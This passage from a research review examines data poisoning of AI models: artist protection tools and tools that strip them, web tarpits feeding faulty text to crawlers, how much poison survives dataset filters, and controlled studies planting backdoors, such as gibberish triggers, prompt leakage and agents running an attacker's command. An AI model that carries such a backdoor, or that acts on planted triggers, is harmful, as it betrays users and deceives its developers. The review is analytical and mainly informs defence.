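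They also report that poisoning 250 concepts with 100 altered images each (25,000 in total) made SDXL's pictures bad in general, including for prompts nobody had attacked. If the update used the same 100,000 clean images as the other tests, a fifth of its training images were poisoned, a share that no group of outsiders is likely to reach.

### Undoing the protection

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade themselves, and none worked well. Discarding the images that were hardest for a clean model to learn from removed 47% of the altered ones, but the remaining 159 of 300 were still enough for the attack to work. Filtering out images that matched their captions poorly was about as ineffective, as was replacing the captions with machine-written ones. These were general-purpose filters, and they acknowledged that a customised one might do better.

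*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that detects pictures altered by Nightshade and removes the alteration. Because anyone can run Nightshade, the researchers could produce as many altered pictures as they liked to train the detector. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. The tool then estimated the alteration in each picture and removed it, which made the picture usable for training again.

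To get 100 altered images for a single concept past a detector that misses one in 5,000, artists would have to place about 500,000. A future version of Nightshade might evade this detector, but pictures that artists have already published would keep the old alteration.

Shan and colleagues wrote that if developers discard every image that carries Nightshade, the tool works as a "do-not-train" mark that developers can't ignore. This is a good answer to a detector that only discards images, but it doesn't help against LightShed's second step, which removes the mark and keeps the image.

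Simpler methods have defeated Glaze too. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) simulated a forger who has only protected pictures. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they cleaned 18 protected pictures with standard image-processing software and fine-tuned an image generator on them, then fine-tuned another on the unprotected originals. Paid raters compared the outputs.

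If the cleaning had removed the protection perfectly, raters would have preferred the forger's pictures half the time. With the best single cleaning method, they preferred them more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the work. When the forger used an ordinary fine-tuning program and no cleaning, raters preferred the pictures made from Glazed art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%.

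Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists as raters, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools didn't work. The raters were therefore non-artists, who might have missed failures that artists would have noticed.

After hearing of the results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which resists the methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues reply that the artist always has to act first. Once a forger has saved a protected picture, nobody can improve its protection, and the forger can wait for a better way to remove it.

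The removal tools have since become easier to use. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted general-purpose image models to remove the noise from protected pictures. This worked in all eight of their case studies, which covered watermarks, protection against deepfakes and protection of artists' styles. For images protected with Mist, people judged the results better than LightShed's. The researchers also tried to design alterations that would survive this treatment, but failed.

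These results undermine Glaze more than Nightshade, because a forger with 18 pictures can easily clean each one, while a developer with several hundred million must first decide that cleaning them is worth the expense. A developer who doesn't know that the poisoned pictures are there won't bother. However, none of these experiments shows that Nightshade has harmed a commercial image generator.

### Talk and action on Reddit

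To learn how many people use such tools, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. Of these, 21 exist to oppose, support or argue about AI, and four discuss it in general. The researchers used a keyword search and a language model to find 3,312 posts about a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those posts, or 4.6%, involved data poisoning.

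The 4.6% figure is low partly because the study classifies most posts about Nightshade as "image cloaking", together with Glaze, since both tools alter pictures. Nightshade was the most-mentioned tool, with 465 mentions against 64 for Poison Fountain, so counting it as poisoning would make the figure several times higher.

The study also uses "action" loosely, counting any post that proposed an action, asked how to carry one out or discussed one in any depth. The researchers read 465 whole discussion threads about nine of the tools, and 57 contained a claim that somebody had deployed one. Reddit is also only one of the places where artists and site owners talk.

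Poison Fountain's developer runs a dedicated Reddit community, wrote 53.6% of the posts there, and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few people who maintain a shared service, while most participants promote, discuss or doubt it. But a single generator can supply any number of websites, and each new version takes effect on all of them at once.

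### Does faulty text and code pass the filters?

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand for false facts, broken logic, and calls to software functions that don't exist or don't work that way. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the code responses and 69.6% of the text responses. They checked only Poison Fountain's output, and ordinary code on the web has bugs too, so the audit doesn't show how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

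They then ran the code through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. The pipeline checks the form of a file, not whether the program works, and the code that passed was about as faulty as the code that went in.

This result applies to code in public repositories, where StarCoder2 gets its data. Poison Fountain gives its code to web crawlers, so somebody would have to upload that code to a public repository before the result applied to it.

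Zhang and colleagues ran text from all three tools through the pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, which apply stricter and more varied filters.

| Share that passed | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

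If all the pages that passed the filters were English, Poison Fountain's text did worse than ordinary English pages in both FineWeb and C4. Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English, so on that assumption about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. Poison Fountain's text did better than web pages overall, but that comparison includes non-English pages, and these pipelines keep English text.

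DCLM's figures say little, because its pipeline rejected nearly everything in the test, including 98.8% of documents already in FineWeb.

The errors did not affect which documents the filters removed. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a single formatting rule, and the genuine technical documentation it imitates broke that rule even more often. Formatting also affects whether tarpit pages survive filtering, sometimes greatly, and the pipelines differ in what they reject.

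The filters also did not single out poison that is known to work. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of poisoned examples from published attacks, and each passed at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart.

They suggest that developers check whether code runs and whether claims are true. Language models may not yet be a cheap way to do this. Six models given the same instructions as the human checkers agreed with the human verdicts much less than the humans agreed with each other.

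### Traces in Common Crawl and FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues next looked for evidence that crawlers had collected any of this material. They used Reddit posts to identify eight public web locations, which they call endpoints, where people said a tool was running. They searched for each endpoint in Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 and read the stored pages.

| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents |
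|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five others | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The people who built the tools run all three of the endpoints with captures. One of the other five was an independent site serving Poison Fountain's output, and Common Crawl had no record of it. This is weak evidence against the idea that many small volunteer sites will fill the archives, and it fits Common Crawl's known tendency to take few pages from sites that nobody links to.

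The true total is higher than 564. Common Crawl also holds 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which the researchers left out because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Poison Fountain generates new text for nearly every request, so searching for copies would miss most of its output on unknown sites.

Not every page captured by Common Crawl reaches a training dataset, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, which at the time contained crawls up to June 2025. Only Nepenthes was both running and captured early enough to appear in it. The researchers scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had together captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages. Its timestamp matched the original capture to the second. In the simulation, 3.0% of the stored Nepenthes pages passed the reproduced FineWeb pipeline, which also predicts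 about one page in 36.

The 564 documents are more than twice the roughly 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but most would not survive filtering. At a 3.0% pass rate, about 15 of the 495 Nepenthes pages would get into a corpus built the way FineWeb is. Even if every page from the other two endpoints got through, the total would be 84. Iocaine's pages would add almost nothing, because the same pipeline rejected all 2,000 pages tested. At 84 documents every six months, collecting 250 would take about a year and a half of crawls.

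Even 250 of these documents wouldn't produce a backdoor. The documents in that experiment all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, whereas each Poison Fountain document contains different mistakes, and Nepenthes pages don't teach any particular behavior. If faulty documents make a model worse in general, the effect probably depends much more on their share of the corpus, and one page in 443 million is about 0.0000002%. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the data they collected.

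There is no comparable count for pictures. The study left image tools out of its search, and a download figure in the millions doesn't show how many altered pictures artists have published or how many are in a dataset. Running Foerster and colleagues' detector over a public image collection could probably produce such a count.

An easy first step for developers who want to keep this material out is to block the endpoints named in public Reddit posts. This would have removed all three endpoints that Common Crawl had captured.

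### Is it justified?

Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade as a response to an imbalance of power between artists and developers. Courts and legislators move slowly, companies can ignore opt-outs, and artists can't check whether they have. Nightshade makes unlicensed pictures risky to use, which gives developers a reason to ask first. Shan and colleagues hope this will push both sides towards licensing. They could also argue that nobody has to download an altered picture, and that a developer who pays for a clean copy avoids the risk.

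The argument that poisoning gives artists bargaining power depends on a credible threat, and LightShed has made the threat much less credible. The evidence is better that refusing access to crawlers and relying on the law create bargaining power, at least for large publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, blocked popular AI crawlers but admitted those of OpenAI, with which they had licensing agreements. An individual illustrator can't get such a deal by editing a robots.txt file, so the people Nightshade is meant to help have poor alternatives.

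In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can manipulate models this way but doubts that it amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

Protest poisoning also harms users. Someone who asks a poisoned model for working code has usually had no say in how its developer collected the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes this collateral damage its main objection. In the clearest case so far, groups that deliberately spread false stories got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The error presumably came from retrieval and not training, but it still misled members of the public.

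The self-defence argument therefore fits some tools better than others. Glaze affects only models trained on the artist's own work. Nightshade can affect everyone who uses a model, but only if its developer scraped the altered pictures. The false material Poison Fountain supplies has no connection to the work of the site owners who serve it. Blocking the crawler would protect their pages equally well, so this material only adds harm to the model, which is what Poison Fountain's makers want.

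Poison can also miss crawlers that hide their identity. Many tools decide what to serve based on the name a crawler gives, but Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots send crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers. A site that relies on names would serve those crawlers the real page and poison the crawlers that identify themselves accurately.

Obeying robots.txt doesn't always keep a crawler away from poisoned pages either. Zhang and colleagues found that the robots.txt file on the Nepenthes site bars crawlers only from its downloads, so crawlers that follow the rules can still enter the maze. Poison Fountain answers even a request for robots.txt with generated text. Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, collected pages from both sites.

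That matters because academic groups that can't afford their own crawlers depend on Common Crawl's archive. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *scraping* page, Tori Noble notes that journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive also rely on automated access to the web, but she acknowledges that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline. The largest AI companies can pay for better filters and licensed data, so poison in public archives may well do the most damage to people with the least money to remove it.

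Blocking crawlers harms open datasets even when no one poisons anything, because the sites that block are not a random sample. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those rated low. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 crawls, the share of text from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking may not explain the whole fall, and the share of FineWeb that scored well for educational value rose slightly over a similar period.

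## Controlled training runs: how much poison changes a model

In controlled training runs, researchers put a known amount of poison directly into the training data, so the results don't depend on inclusion probability. The largest model they pretrained in the studies below has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

### Four aims at one dose

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Randomly scattered poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data, first with worked examples and then with comparisons between better and worse answers.

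They trained a separate set of models for each of four aims.

| Aim | What the poisoned model should do | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Prompt extraction | Repeat the text it was given, including private instructions | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
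| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No less safe than clean models |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or one false claim, over its rival | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The test for belief manipulation was fairly loose. The researchers checked which of two answers the model rated as more probable, one favouring the planted choice and the other its rival. A model can rate "HP printers are better" above "Epson printers are better" and still give neither answer when a user asks.

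Zhang, Rando and colleagues changed their explanation for the failed jailbreak. In 2024 they wrote that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor, but by the conference version (2025) they had concluded that the models never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training. The jailbreak result is therefore not evidence that safety training removes backdoors. It may partly reflect how weak the models were. The team's training run was 5% as long as the original model's, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained original. A better model might have learned to answer harmful requests coherently from the same poison.

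They tested lower doses only for making the model output gibberish, the easiest aim. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider could control 0.1% of a training corpus, because someone who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of the corpus they sampled from. The same attack on Dolma 3 would reach only about 0.004% of the documents. That is enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody knows whether it is enough for the other aims.

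### 250 documents

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a fixed share of poison means more poisoned pages as models grow. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a run of random tokens. The aim was again to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger.

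The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, which has 13 billion. They did not affect the largest model far less than the smallest, as would be expected if the share of poison decided the outcome.

The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a value of 100 means the average token had roughly a 1% chance. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

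No model responded reliably to 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 documents had raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model by the end of training, and by 400 to 500 in the 7-billion and 13-billion models. The smallest model therefore had the weakest backdoor, even though poison made up the largest share of its training data. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

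The two largest models began to respond after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have used only slightly too few. Halving or doubling the clean text hardly changed how many poisoned documents the smaller models needed.

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by continuing to train a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed to see more poisoned examples when each batch, the group of examples that a model learns from in one step, contained many of them. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

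This casts doubt on Anthropic's remark that the finding gives attackers little help because someone who could guarantee one poisoned page in a corpus "could always simply make the webpage bigger". If training software split a huge page across many steps, the page could work like many pages. If most of it landed in a few steps, it might well fail. The experiments didn't vary document length, so they can't show whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters.

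The 250-document result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. They chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is easy to measure in a model without post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

### A preference between two brands

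In the training half of their study, Graf and colleagues tested poison that favoured one member of a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is closer to what a propagandist or an advertiser would want. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter from Dolma 3's web text, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. As in the belief-manipulation test, they compared the probabilities of two answers, but here the answers differed only in that the two names were swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

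In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the poison shifted the score by 11.2 points at the lowest dose, 18.7 at the middle dose (0.01%) and 19.0 at the highest, so the effect barely grew beyond the middle dose. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, and the shifts fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. Shifts that small may be chance, because unpoisoned models of different sizes scored anywhere from 51% to 57%.

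Smaller models kept more of the preference after fine-tuning. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model went from 18.6 points to 7.4, keeping about 40%, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. At the lowest dose, the shifts after fine-tuning ranged from 1.5 to 4.2 points, with no clear trend by size.

### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. The poisoned model was meant to run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's computer when a trigger appeared, and otherwise behave normally. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poison, and then turned the models into command-line agents with three stages of clean post-training.

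The triggers were either ordinary text that would appear by itself in certain users' requests or a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. The table also gives the rate for a single try. All figures are for models that had finished post-training, averaged over three runs, using the more effective of the two styles of poison.

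| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. The right figure for the risk in a single encounter is 50.9%. No average rose above 4% with the other style of poison.

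The backdoor was hard to notice because poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and, on prompts without the trigger, produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. Clean models never produced it.

Lower doses were much less effective. In single runs of the 4-billion model with the rare string, the 32-try rate fell from 20.0% at a 0.1% dose to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the lowest dose to noise. That dose was 2,500 documents, and its one-try rate was 0.07%.

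They also tried 250 documents at all three sizes, and the agents never produced the command. But these documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contain only about an eighth as much text.

### Count or percentage

The dose in tokens puts the experiments on a common scale. The token counts come from multiplying each study's shares or document numbers.

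| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 100,000 | No clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 168,000 | No reliable effect before post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | Strong effect before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Clear effect after post-training |
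| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference, 1.3 billion parameters | 520,000 | 11.2 points before post-training, 2.3 after |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, after post-training |

The two gibberish studies both put the threshold between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, although one measured poison in percentages and the other in documents. About half a million poisoned tokens had a strong effect on gibberish output, a moderate effect on a base model's preferences and almost none on an agent's commands. An outsider can therefore infer little from the 250-document figure about how much poison any other behaviour needs.

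Graf and colleagues report their doses as percentages, but the number of poisoned tokens fits their results for base models better. Larger models had more training text, so a small model with a high share of poison was sometimes trained on about as many poisoned tokens as a large model with a tenth of that share.

| Poison tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
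| About 270,000 | 65 million at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the shifts are within two points of each other, despite a tenfold difference in share. The second row fits this pattern less well. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution, and these runs can't separate the two effects.

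If the number of poisoned tokens, rather than their share of the corpus, also determined the effect in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, about half a million would noticeably shift the base model's preference. That is about 10,000 surviving comments of 50 tokens each, compared with 1.2 million at a constant share of 0.001%. But Olmo 3's corpus is over a hundred times larger than the largest one in the experiment, so this is a long extrapolation, and post-training would probably remove much of the shift.

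Most of the other evidence comes from fine-tuning, where datasets are small and researchers can do many runs. It is less relevant here because outsiders can rarely reach a developer's fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are a weak test of whether adding clean data dilutes the poison.

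*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite. Its poison targeted Catholicism, and the measure was how often the model mentioned it. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the count at the same percentage did not increase the effect. The experiment used only two dataset sizes. The count may matter for a backdoor and the percentage for a general disposition, but the brand preferences in the table above are also a disposition, and they mostly follow the count.

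Clean examples can reduce the number of poisoned ones needed to install a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German when the user had a particular name. A 4-billion-parameter model needed about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones, but only a few thousand when clean examples were mixed in. *SilentCall* suggests this is because the clean examples teach the model when not to show the behaviour.

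In *Homeopathic Learning*, a backdoor planted with only 500 poisoned examples weakened once there were so many clean examples that the average batch contained less than one poisoned one. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor persisted with as many as 400,000 clean ones. The idea that the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome is therefore a good approximation over a wide range, but it probably fails when those examples are both few and very thinly spread.

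### Do larger models keep more of it?

Hu and colleagues found that larger models keep more of a backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that they keep less of a preference. One explanation is that clean text competes with the poison. A rare trigger appears only in the poison, so no clean text contradicts what the model learns about it. But a corpus contains plenty of ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus, and a larger corpus contains more.

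The evidence for this is poor. In the first row of the preference table, the 709-million model read about 11 times as much clean text as the 65-million one for about the same amount of poison, yet its preference shifted slightly more. The preference faded during fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples, which presumably contained little about aircraft makers. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements, found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. If clean text protected a model's beliefs, the common facts should have shifted least. In the agent experiment, the rare string, which has no competing text, worked much less well than the trigger made of ordinary text, although the prompts presented the two triggers differently.

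Differences in measurement explain part of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison and each fine-tuned model in a chat format, so some of the loss may come from the change of format. Hu and colleagues used the chat format throughout. Their backdoor hardly showed in most base models, because those models had not yet learned the format, and it emerged during fine-tuning. Their use of 32 tries also makes a backdoor look stronger, but the one-try rates rise with size too, so the number of tries can't explain the whole trend.

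The amount of training also differs. Every agent model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the 0.6-billion model and 25 for the 4-billion model. Developers don't normally scale models that way. When Hu and colleagues gave each model a corpus matched to its size, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each rate comes from a single run, and the results vary a lot. The 20.8% is more than twice the best rate from the three main runs at that size, even though those runs had ten times as much poison.

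Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. They spread the poison over 100 different comparisons, so each one presumably got about 1 million tokens, compared with 52 million for a single brand pair at the highest dose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also used different documents and a different post-training recipe, which might matter more than the size of the model.

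The claim that larger models are more vulnerable rests mainly on one kind of backdoor, tested in three sizes of model trained on the same text. The claim that larger models lose planted preferences rests on three pairs of brands, one fine-tuning recipe and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Neither group planted both kinds of poison in the same models, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

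### Losing quality in general

An attacker, or a protester, may want only to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's performance on clean text falls as the poisoned share of its training tokens, ε, increases. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the poison and measured

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

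The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a. The exponent *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

That is surprising, because a simple argument predicts *a* = 2. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss, or error, and with poison in the data the loss is a weighted average:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ).

Let θ₀ be the best parameters for clean data. At that point the clean loss is at the bottom of a bowl, so its slope is zero. Adding a little poison moves the lowest point of the average by an amount proportional to ε:

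θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of the poison's loss at θ₀ and H describes how sharply the clean loss curves there. Near the bottom of a bowl, height grows with the square of the distance from the lowest point. The parameters have moved a distance proportional to ε, so the clean loss rises in proportion to ε². Under this law, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage, and small doses hardly matter.

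Halder and colleagues prove that any smooth model of this kind gives only whole-number powers, so a fractional exponent needs another ingredient. They propose that useful information is concentrated in rare, extreme examples, and that training limits how much any one example can count. Call the limit τ. A low limit throws away information from the rare clean examples, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). A high limit lets poison count for more, which causes an error of about ε × τ^γ. Here β and γ are positive constants that depend on the data. The two errors balance when

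τ^(−β) = ε × τ^γ, so τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)),

and each error is then about ε^(β/(β+γ)). The loss again grows with the square of the error, which gives *a* = 2β/(β+γ). If β and γ are equal, *a* is 1, and a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage.

They also solve a simplified model exactly, a form of linear regression in which a number *q* sets how rare extreme examples are. The exponent is *q*/(*q*+2) when the ratio of data to parameters is fixed, and 2 − 2/*q* when data is so plentiful that the ratio hardly matters. For *q* = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenth of the poison does about a fifth of the damage in the first case and about a thirtieth in the second.

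Applying this model to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time has a similar effect to the limit τ. Their experiments used larger doses than the backdoor studies, and extending the curve down to the doses outsiders could reach is risky. Still, even a small exponent doesn't help protesters much. If *a* were 0.5 and the law held at such low doses, poison at one page in 443 million (the share of Nepenthes pages in the searched part of FineWeb) would do about 2,000 times less damage than poison at 1%. Under the square law, it would do about 20 trillion times less.

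### Removing or containing a backdoor

Further training on clean text weakened the German-language backdoor slowly over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had tested only three mixtures, so they declined to say why. In the agent experiment, post-training had little effect. The 32-try rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

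Hu and colleagues therefore recommend watching what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command, and a developer can restrict its permissions, ask a person to confirm risky actions, or screen commands before they run. *SilentCall* describes a detector for hidden tool calls that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless calls. Screening doesn't help with a planted preference, which appears only as an ordinary-looking answer.

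Anthropic argues that poisoning favours the defender, since the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Artists who use Glaze are at a disadvantage against forgers for the same reason, because they have to act first. But the developer has to know roughly what to look for, and a model with a well-made backdoor passes the usual tests.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

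None of these experiments involved a frontier model. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as the 600-million-parameter model was trained on. Olmo 3's training mix, at 5.93 trillion tokens, is another 23 times larger, and commercial developers may use more. Claiming that 250 documents would plant a gibberish backdoor in a model trained on that much data means assuming that the number needed stays constant over another increase about as large as the one tested. It may well do so, since the pattern showed no sign of weakening up to 13 billion parameters. For the agent backdoor, the range tested is narrower and the results are noisier.

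Commercial models also go through much longer post-training than any of the test models, and many developers now add a midtraining stage on selected high-quality data. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how that stage affects poison. The poison might fade, as the German-language backdoor did, or, if some of it passes the selection, the extra weight given to the selected data might strengthen it.

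Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at several doses, then check after each later stage which ones still work. This would add little cost, because the developers are already paying for the training runs.

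## Data voids: why dominating one topic is cheaper than dominating a corpus

In the training runs, poison was measured as a share of the whole corpus or as a fixed number of documents. But someone who wants a model to repeat one claim competes mainly with other documents on that subject, and some subjects have hardly any. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The idea comes from web search and needs some adjustment to fit a training corpus.

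### From search results to training data

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the available material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly entries that weather and property sites generate for every town in the country. A person with an agenda could have put a website on that first page with little effort. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to the second page.

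Other voids last only a few hours. Almost nobody searched for Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then tried to link the town and the gunman with antifa, the left-wing movement, knowing search engines had few other results to show. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results, and *Newsweek* had repeated the claim in a headline. Golebiewski and boyd's longer 2019 report sorts voids into five kinds, which Diggit Magazine lists as breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

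*What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), a paper on manipulative web design, extends the idea of data voids to training. It defines a data void as a query with less than a threshold amount of authoritative content indexed for it, and describes an attacker who places pages in these voids so that crawlers collect them to train future models.

In a search engine, one planted page near the top of the results can be enough, while a hundred further down achieve nothing. Training uses every page that survives curation, regardless of its search rank, so the number of planted pages matters. A data void that lasts a few hours after a news event has usually filled by the time anyone trains a model. Newly coined terms work better for poisoning training data, because no honest page uses a phrase that somebody has just invented.

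### The arithmetic of one topic

Let *c* be the number of honest documents on a topic in the finished corpus, meaning those the outsider didn't plant, and let *p* be the number of planted ones. (Here *p* is a count, not the inclusion probability.) Then

planted share = p ÷ (p + c).

As with the radio-repair pages, the size of the corpus matters only if a larger one contains more honest documents on the topic. Turned round, a planted share *s* requires

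p = c × s ÷ (1 − s),

so half of a topic takes as many planted documents as there are honest ones, and 90% takes nine times as many. The table uses invented figures for a crowded topic with 1 million honest documents and a nearly empty one with 50, in a corpus of 10 billion.

| Planted documents | Share of the crowded topic | Share of the nearly empty topic | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
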